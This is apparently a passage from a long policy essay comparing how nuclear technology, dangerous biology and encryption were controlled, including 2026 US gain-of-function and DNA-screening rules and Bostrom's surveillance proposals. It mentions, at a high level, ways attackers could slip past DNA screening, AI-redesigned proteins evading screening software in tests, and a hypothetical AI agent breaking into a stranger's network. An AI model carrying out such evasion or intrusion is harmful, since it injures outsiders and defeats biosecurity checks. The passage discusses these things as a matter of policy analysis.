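The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written for the American government in 1946, argued that inspectors could not control atomic energy if every country ran its own industry. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and operate the dangerous plants, while countries kept the harmless work, such as research with radioactive tracers. Inspectors would not have needed to distinguish civilian from military enrichment, because any national enrichment plant would have been a violation, whatever its owners meant to do with the product.

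Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, with added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the US to destroy its bombs before any controls began, but the US wanted the controls first. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed nearly the opposite approach. The US would help other countries use nuclear technology if they promised to use it peacefully and accepted checks. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, grew out of this offer. The US and other suppliers built research reactors abroad and trained foreign scientists to run them. American officials could see the danger, and a 1957 CIA report observed that a country with a fairly large civilian programme would need relatively little further investment to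 start on weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made this bargain more formal. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. They kept the right to nuclear power for civilian use, including enrichment, and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear programs.

These inspections, called safeguards, are largely bookkeeping. Each country declares how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and sample, and between visits they rely on seals and cameras. They look for a missing amount large enough to matter, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors cannot stop anyone from taking the material, so they aim to notice in time for other governments to react.

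States accepted this intrusion partly because it revealed so little else. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal the secrets of the nuclear industry, but they raised no wider fears for German security. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb. (Safeguards had a serious gap, however, because inspectors mostly saw what a country chose to declare. Iraq signed the treaty and ran a secret enrichment programme alongside its inspected facilities until the Gulf War of 1991. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered countries an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.)

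India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device in a test it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the US. The supplier countries concluded that they could rely on buyers' promises less than they had thought, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under guidelines published in 1978, members agreed to sell listed nuclear items only under safeguards and to show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, which shifted the focus of control from the material to the machines that make it.

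Controlling a technology through the machines it requires becomes harder if those machines get smaller. A wartime American plant at Oak Ridge enriched uranium by forcing gas through porous barriers, in a building about half a mile long that used enormous amounts of electricity. A centrifuge plant, which separates the isotopes by spinning the gas, needs a few per cent of the power for the same work and can fit inside an ordinary-looking building. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took European centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using suppliers in several countries to get round export controls.

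Centrifuges also shorten the step from civilian to military use. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel, at 4 per cent uranium-235, has 24, and weapon-grade uranium, at 90 per cent, has far less than one. Making reactor fuel removes most of the unwanted atoms and takes roughly three-quarters of the total work needed to reach weapon grade. A country with a large civilian plant and a stock of fuel is therefore much closer to a bomb than it might seem from the percentages. Laser enrichment could make plants even smaller. Sandberg notes that the US has used secrecy orders on patents to keep one such method, SILEX, out of the public domain.

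Only a few states have built nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have enriched uranium. This is partly because even a small centrifuge plant takes precision engineering, special materials and years of work. But Germany and Japan could have built bombs and chose not to. Sandberg thinks the system has depended more on political pressure than on legal restrictions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's conduct supports this view. In 2008 it exempted India from its usual condition that buyers accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, mainly because the US wanted it to. A chokepoint gave governments a place to apply pressure, but control still depended on their willingness to apply it.

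### Biology from Asilomar to H5N1

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment where they thought the risk was higher, and that a few experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned their advice into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

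Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research in 1975, and most of them depended on public grants, so the main funder could set terms for nearly the whole field. The scientists also had good reason to comply, since a leak would probably infect laboratory staff first. But the Asilomar meeting was about accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how a similar agreement would hold up against somebody who wanted to do harm.

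The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the Asilomar conference, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. But it lets them keep pathogens for peaceful and protective purposes, and it has no inspectors. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine needs much the same equipment as one that grows it for a weapon.

The Soviet Union helped to launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the deaths did not settle whether the country was violating the treaty. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations lay along a line downwind of a military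 plant.

Countries spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections for the convention, but the US rejected the draft in 2001. Its representative said the inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk, which closely matches the definition of the dead zone. Sandberg, however, thinks that a strong taboo and broad political agreement have helped to keep biological weapons from spreading so far. A treaty that nobody can verify may still help to maintain a taboo, though it is hard to know how much.

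By then the knowledge itself had become a concern. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, carried out a real version of the influenza experiment in Douglas's example. They altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations to look for in birds.

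In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted about a year. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable way of giving the details only to those who needed them. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government had meanwhile insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, which he applied for under protest and received.

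The episode shows how little anyone could control by the time a paper was ready. The work had taken place, many people had heard about it at a conference, and the choice left to the board was between full publication and an awkward partial secrecy. Governments turned to the point before an experiment starts, when a scientist still needs money. The US issued a policy on dual-use research in March 2012, and further ones in 2014, 2017 and 2024. Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes a mixture of regulations and guidance, parts of which applied only to federally funded research. ("Gain of function" means giving an organism a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily.)

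### American research rules in late 2026

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for replacing the 2024 policy. It also ordered a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

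The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 28 July as the day of its release. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for any experiment on a biological agent that meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of significant harm to society. The outcomes are:

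- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist drugs or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

If an experiment might merely have such a result, the government may fund it after a single independent body has reviewed it and found that the ban doesn't cover it. Scientists must attest in writing whether their proposals qualify, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a banned result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Researchers or whole institutions that violate the policy can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy also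 bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern.

The 2012 policy applied only to listed organisms, so a dangerous experiment on an unlisted microbe could fall outside it. The new definition covers any agent, but it is vague. Much ordinary virology changes which cells a virus infects, so the definition's scope depends largely on how reviewers interpret "significant negative societal consequences". Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

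The arrangements are still provisional. Under the policy, agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review body are in place.

The ban does not cover purely computational work or laboratories that take no federal money. Computational work may continue, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. Laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to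 the policy, stopping their work would take new legislation. Sandberg's survey includes a precedent. In 1996, Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private money and state governments kept stem cell research going.

### Screening DNA orders

A scientist can order a gene by typing its sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had built poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered this way, using a published sequence. The price of made-to-order genes has since fallen from dollars per letter of DNA to cents. As it fell, the need to obtain a sample of a pathogen became less of an obstacle, and the DNA supplier became a possible point of control.

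Suppliers screen each order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and by checking who the customer is. If something matches, a staff member investigates before the company ships the order. Companies began screening on their own initiative. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that industry leaders formed a consortium with a shared protocol in 2009, when the government had no guidance specific to them. Voluntary federal guidance followed in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a 2023 executive order made screening a condition of federal funding, and a May 2025 order left the rules uncertain.

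The uncertainty lasted until 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a new national policy, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Anyone who spends federal life sciences money on synthetic DNA or RNA must buy it from an approved supplier. The supplier must screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm the customer's identity, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Under the previous framework, suppliers screened stretches of 200 letters, with changes due in October 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

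The change in who checks suppliers may matter more than the change in length. Suppliers used to vouch for their own screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will now verify it and that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. NIST will also send test orders to see what gets through. The rules take effect in stages, fully by October 2027, so American buyers are still in transition at the end of 2026.

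Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, could let customers bypass suppliers. The policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Machines already in laboratories are exempt, which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins criticises in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it. In the same article, Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries that an attacker could divide an order into pieces too short to screen. Endy, the Stanford bioengineer, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do the job.

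The biggest gap is again sales to private buyers. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may well screen everyone, but that a company with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend the duty to screen, and much of the industry supports this. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter of June 2026 signed by American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The manufacturers have a commercial motive as well as a public one, since those that screen carefully now compete with less careful companies that have lower costs.

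The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio regards synthetic DNA as an outstanding chokepoint. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out its goals for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If an attacker picks a supplier at random, with an 80 per cent chance that it screens and a 90 per cent chance that screening works, the attacker will be caught 72 per cent of the time. But an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid being caught by ordering from one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies that keep attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through. This secrecy is fragile, and it will be lost sooner if attackers can afford to try several suppliers.

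Suppliers in other countries are a further problem. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening without any treaty if they need it to sell in the US. Screening also goes out of date. Hindustan Times reports that in October 2025 researchers found in computer tests that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past the software. They had not shown that the designs would be dangerous, and the companies had fixes ready before the paper appeared. Still, authorities have to keep redefining what they are looking for in DNA, which they don't have to do with uranium.

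### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century governments dominated the field, and American law classed encryption products as munitions. Governments lost that dominance after academics began to publish strong methods in the 1970s. By the 1990s a programmer with an ordinary computer could write encryption software that the best-equipped intelligence agency would struggle to break.

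The US government worried about criminals and foreign spies, and tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Americans could use what they liked at home, but companies generally got permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so someone trying every 40-bit key has to get through at most

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

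of them. Each extra bit doubles the work. A 128-bit key, which American customers could buy, has 2⁸⁸ times as many values, or about 3 × 10²⁶ times. The limit aimed to leave foreign messages weak enough for American agencies to read.

US export limits on the length of encryption keys soon left exported software weak enough for researchers and students to break. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using spare time on computers at his institute and nearby universities. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

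US export rules could not keep strong encryption in the country. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. The rules covered software on a disk but not in a printed book, so MIT Press published PGP's source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and turned it back into software. Sandberg attributes the failure of the controls to how easily algorithms and code can be moved and to the growth of internet trade.

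Online trade changed who wanted encryption. When the main users were armies and banks, a licensing office could deal with them one at a time. Once people began to type their card numbers into websites, every online shop and customer needed strong encryption. Foreign companies sold it, and American companies complained that the licensing rules were giving the market to these competitors. In the terms of Vaynman and Volpe's theory, encryption became highly integrated. It had never been distinguishable, since the same algorithm protects a bank transfer and a drug dealer's message.

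The US government tried to create a chokepoint in hardware. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while officials kept a copy of each key to use with legal authority. Hardly anyone outside the government bought one, because people could get encryption to which officials had no key. In January 2000 the government dropped most of its export restrictions on commercial encryption products.

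The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, which the intelligence agencies presumably valued. They also left behind weak code that was still putting Americans at risk fifteen years after the rules ended, although the rules had been aimed at foreigners. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using them.

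### Comparing the three

Secrecy about the basic science failed each time. Control lasted longest where misuse also required something expensive to make and hard to hide, as is still true of nuclear weapons. Biology has had weaker chokepoints, first the few laboratories with the necessary skill, then grant-givers, and now DNA suppliers. Each gives authorities leverage over people who work openly. As Sandberg says, research and business are easier to restrict than the technology itself, because scientists and companies want funding and try to obey the law. The people biosecurity officials fear most have neither motive. Encryption required only a computer, so authorities had nothing left to control once the code was public.

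Demand for the three technologies differed as much as their physical properties did, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Most governments decided they were safer without nuclear weapons, and hardly anybody wants a deadlier virus, but almost everyone with an internet connection wanted encryption. Great powers also put far more effort into stopping the spread of nuclear weapons than into controlling the other two technologies. Three cases are too few to show how much of the success in limiting nuclear weapons is due to scarce uranium and how much to diplomacy, or whether it would last if enrichment became very cheap.

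The encryption case is the closest guide to what happens after somebody publishes an AI model's weights. It is less useful for understanding the training of frontier models, which takes large numbers of specialised chips. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that states may do better to agree on how they behave than on what they possess. They acknowledge that, under such agreements, others can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

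The failure of the encryption controls was also fairly harmless, and in many ways good, since the technology mostly protects people. It shows that a government can lose control of software, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the software were much more destructive. None of the three cases involves a technology that can take harmful steps of its own while doing a task. Asilomar comes closest because it dealt with harm that nobody wanted. But the biologists there would have been among the first to fall ill, whereas if a company's AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer network, the stranger bears much of the damage.

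## Surveillance and global government as a remedy for very easy misuse

Governments could control uranium, research grants and DNA suppliers. In the easy nukes scenario they would have nothing comparable to control, because the ingredients are already in every house. Bostrom concludes that a world facing such a weapon would have to change how it is governed. Much of the criticism of his paper is about whether that change would be worse than the danger.

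People in a well-run country can easily miss how weak policing is in the semi-anarchic default condition, Nick Bostrom's term for the present world order. Nearly everyone disapproves of murder and every state forbids it, yet people commit it every day. Societies survive this because most murderers kill one person, but they would not survive the same failure rate if each murderer could destroy a city.

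### Four ways to stabilize the world

Bostrom considers four ways to avoid the devastation that the vulnerable world hypothesis predicts by default: restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He expects little from the first two.

Halting technology in general would mean stopping inventive work almost everywhere on Earth. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, his term for an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Giving up particular lines of research is more sensible, though it delays the danger without removing it. He would discourage work on laser enrichment, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for bombs being easier to build.

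Changing motives fails against easy nukes because halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization barely lowers the risk. It could work better on states, because there are so few of them. If two nuclear rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, a weapon that rewarded striking first would be much less alarming. To consider the motives of ordinary people, Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of humanity. Making people altruistic enough to resist any saving below 2 per cent would help only if the actual saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

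That leaves policing and global governance, which deal with different vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: individuals can cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Essential | Needed if some states won't police |
| Type-2a: powerful states gain by causing it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker largely unharmed | Little help, and may make things worse | Essential |
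| Type-2b: many small harms add up | Much worse global warming | Ordinary enforcement after the fact is usually enough | Needed to make every state do its part |
| Type-0: a technology hides a danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Little help | Little help |

Some dangers call for both surveillance and a global authority. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it did so out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Under his hypothesis, the global authority could be one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency, rather than a world government in the usual sense.

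In the last row, nobody intends harm, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead by mistake. The American Castle Bravo test of 1954 was a smaller mistake of this kind. Scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute, an error that more policing would not have corrected.

### What the surveillance would involve

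Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a scheme he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software interprets the sound and pictures as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Encryption, which defeated the controls of the 1990s, would not prevent this surveillance, since the cameras would see what people typed. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how else a government could use the system.

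Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. The $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of what the equipment and staff would cost. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be nearly $1.1 trillion a year, which is below 1 per cent of world output when adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, but about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. Bostrom expects that at this price the scheme would save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

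Making such a system reliable is harder than paying for it. Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million implies about 8,000 people worldwide. If they all tried, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would let eight through. With easy nukes, that would mean eight ruined cities, which is horrific but well short of his threshold for the devastation of civilization. If a single success could kill billions, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000 to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping everyone.

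False alarms are a consideration on the other side. Bostrom thinks that after a few major cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, staying within that ratio requires an alarm that wrongly flags no more than one innocent person in 10,000. An alarm that was wrong about one person in a hundred would flag some 80 million people worldwide. Officers could clear many of them by looking at the footage, but only if preparing an attack looks different from ordinary life, and a man carrying glass and a battery does not look suspicious. This is the problem of distinguishability again, applied to individuals instead of weapons.

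Governments also could not wait until the danger appeared. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining, a week later, how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days of warning, while a surveillance system like his Panopticon would take years to build. Global governance would probably take longer still. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades, spent well over ten trillion dollars on the weapons and achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

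Bostrom says the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true. He does not claim that anyone should pursue these measures, all things considered, and he leaves it to others to weigh this reason against competing ones.

### A bomb made from ordinary uranium

Between easy nukes and real ones lies a large middle ground. One amateur, who disclaims any special knowledge of nuclear strategy, has explored it in a thought experiment about "semi-easy nukes". In this alternative history, the world learns in 1950 that a nuclear bomb needs only ordinary, unenriched uranium packed in TNT. (Real uranium doesn't explode this way.)

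Enrichment plants would no longer matter, so governments would have to control the mines. They would ban private possession of uranium and give up nuclear power. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed international ownership of the mines four years earlier, but in this scenario it would be almost the only defence left. Controlling the mines would probably keep bombs from most individuals but would not keep them from states, since North America, the Soviet Union, China, India and several African countries all have large deposits.

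The means of delivery would be a second control point. In 1950 nobody had intercontinental missiles and few countries had long-range bombers, so a poor country with a bomb might have to smuggle it into an enemy port by ship. Great powers would guard missile technology closely and trade only with trusted allies. But weak states would lack submarines that could survive an attack and strike back, which would tempt their enemies to strike first. Anonymous attacks would also become more attractive, because so many countries could be responsible.

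The author sets out a scale of possible outcomes, from the most centralized to the least:

1. A single world government with total surveillance, probably after a third world war.
2. A close alliance of all the major governments.
3. A few rival empires that keep bombs from rebels and punish rogue states.
4. A more violent Cold War, in which each bloc tries to stop the spread of bombs but also arms the other's enemies.
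5. Many nuclear-armed neighbours in regional stand-offs, with occasional wars between them.
6. Fragmentation, in which independence movements succeed everywhere and local stand-offs keep breaking down into nuclear attacks.

He guesses that the world would try the third, which might also be the best available, though it would depend on Soviet and Chinese cooperation and some bombs would still go off. It would be repressive, and it might not work, because the same bombs that gave empires a reason to keep their colonies would also help the colonies resist. If nuclear wars stayed local, the great powers could tolerate them and guard their own borders, but if the wars tended to draw in other countries, policing the whole world would be worth far more.

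All this is guesswork, with no model behind it, but it is a useful corrective to Bostrom's starker cases. It suggests that a somewhat less dangerous technology might require something well short of world government, and that this halfway arrangement may look more like a handful of empires than a stronger United Nations.

### Speeding up protective technology

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom, who proposed the principle in 2002, points out that it makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order still matters. A vaccine is worth more if it arrives before an engineered virus than after. He also answers scientists who say that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. If their work didn't make the discovery happen any sooner, it would be a waste of effort,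 and if it did, even a month could matter.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has popularized a related idea called d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralized) acceleration. Nielsen thinks the two ideas overlap considerably, but that Buterin puts more emphasis on getting markets to favour protective technology. Nielsen thinks neither of them has worked out how to do this. Markets undersupply protection because much of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it. Nielsen mentions new financial instruments and taxes on harmful side effects, including a possible "AI danger tax", but says the proposal needs thorough analysis.

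The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and defends faster progress in all areas. It assumes that every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn. Drawing many balls at once would then make the antidote more likely to arrive in time, but the effect is small unless the handful is very large. Suppose the urn holds 100 inventions, including one black ball and its antidote. The black ball comes before the antidote in half of cases if people draw one ball at a time, and in about 45 per cent if they draw ten at a time.

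The essay's argument about speed is better. If invention went twice as fast, the wait between a danger and its remedy would be half as long. But the danger would also arrive sooner, and governments would have less time to prepare. Speed would not help at all if no remedy exists, which Bostrom thinks possible for nuclear explosions. The essay is more convincing about enforcement. A ban on laser enrichment would bind companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want it for power stations, far more than it would bind North Korea, so a badly aimed policy could hold back the peaceful uses of a technology while its military uses continued.

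Choosing what to speed up also requires knowing what is dangerous. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a random draw, when researchers could map the possible technologies and find the black balls beforehand. He compares such researchers to a good mechanic, who knows what tends to fail in a car without knowing every part. The comparison makes the proposal look better than it is, because mechanics learn from thousands of earlier breakdowns and nobody has seen a black ball. A detailed map would also help anyone looking for a weapon, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can raise the risk in this way.

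### When the remedy becomes the catastrophe

A state with enough surveillance to stop every terrorist could also suppress its political opponents. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would have to stay in power to protect anyone, and would therefore hunt down dissenters and look for scapegoats. States have also come closest so far to Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. By the essay's figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people. A world government might end conquest, but it could still kill people under its own rule, as the Khmer Rouge did when they killed a large share of Cambodia's population.

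Bostrom concedes that total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Even a 1 per cent annual risk of capture grows to 63 per cent over a century, and the victims would have no foreign country to flee to.

His main reply is that design can reduce the risk. Under what he calls structured transparency, the system would run only if several independent parties consented, and each official would see only the information they needed. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny could be worth accepting. The point about forestalling a worse project is plausible, but it assumes that careful people would still control the system when the panic came. Whether the added risk is worth accepting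 depends on the probabilities of a black ball and of lasting tyranny, and nobody knows how to estimate either.

Ćirković suspects that surveillance would also create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so opposing it would leave fewer people who want to attack, though a novel is thin evidence for this. In the earlier arithmetic, surveillance lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, while oppression raises the number of people who try. If the system stopped 99 attempts in 100, oppression would have to multiply attempts a hundredfold to cancel the gain. The effect is much more worrying if the system is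 harsh but misses many attempts, or if it collapses and leaves its enemies behind.

Nielsen dislikes Bostrom's scheme but thinks people dismiss surveillance too quickly. He asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proof only where it applies. He is encouraged by how badly existing systems are designed, because there should be obvious ways to improve them. Most have little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they rarely divide the work among people with different motives.

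He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done little harm. But Apple cannot imprison him, as he more or less admits, and preventive policing would add the power to arrest people. He offers no design, so for now his proposal is a research question.

### Consent without an explanation

A government that wants such powers faces the same dilemma as Szilard in the easy nukes story, because it would have to reveal the secret to justify them. If it gives no reason, people who object to being governed on evidence they are not allowed to see might publish the secret. Bostrom cites the American magazine *The Progressive*, which in the late 1970s published an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued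 that secrecy let the people who ran the nuclear programme carry on as usual.

One person is enough to reveal a secret. If 100 people know it and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of deciding to publish it, the chance that somebody does is 87 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Letting judges or legislators examine the evidence in private would make the controls more accountable, but more people could then leak it. Even a hint can be enough to give a secret away. According to Nielsen, the weapons designer Ted Taylor told a journalist that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb but refused to describe it, and a physicist who read the interview then worked out a design.

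Officials can often describe a danger without explaining how to cause it. For example, the public can know that DNA suppliers screen their orders without learning how to make a virus. Officials couldn't do this with easy nukes, because a ban on glass and batteries would reveal most of the recipe. Bostrom also fears that the will to act may never appear without the proof that a few destroyed cities would provide.

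### Partial measures

Bostrom recommends starting with narrower steps in fields where a black ball seems most likely. In biology, these include background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of equipment, protection for whistleblowers and stricter checks on customers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA as a service, so that individuals would not own synthesizers. In a partial version of the Panopticon, only people on a list of "heightened concern" would wear the tag. He warns that such steps cover only some scenarios and may not last. But a temporary measure may still be enough, for example if it holds for ten years and a vaccine or a better filter arrives in eight.

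Some dangers would survive even perfect policing. Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that harmless inventions can add up to a vulnerable world, because each makes society depend on more things that can fail. If a system needs all its parts, and part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - F_i).$$

With 100 parts that each fail once in a thousand years, at least one fails in nearly one year out of ten. Companies may not know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

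Manheim expects companies to underinvest in resilience because they would suffer only part of the damage from a wider collapse. He concedes that his conclusion rests on several assumptions, including that efficiency keeps taking priority over robustness in at least one critical system and that weak points stay hard to find. Computer networks are a partial counterexample, since engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. If he is right, restricting technology and governing it globally would still help, but watching for terrorists would not. He would put more money into technologies that make societies resilient and look for shared points of failure in advance. A worldwide surveillance system that every country relied on would itself be a shared point of failure.

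## How public support changes after accidents and attacks

Bostrom expects that people would accept far stricter controls once an easily made weapon had destroyed a few cities. Nobody can test that, but pollsters have tracked public opinion through several smaller shocks. One of the best documented is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

On 28 March 1979, a valve in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped. Most studies have found no health effects.

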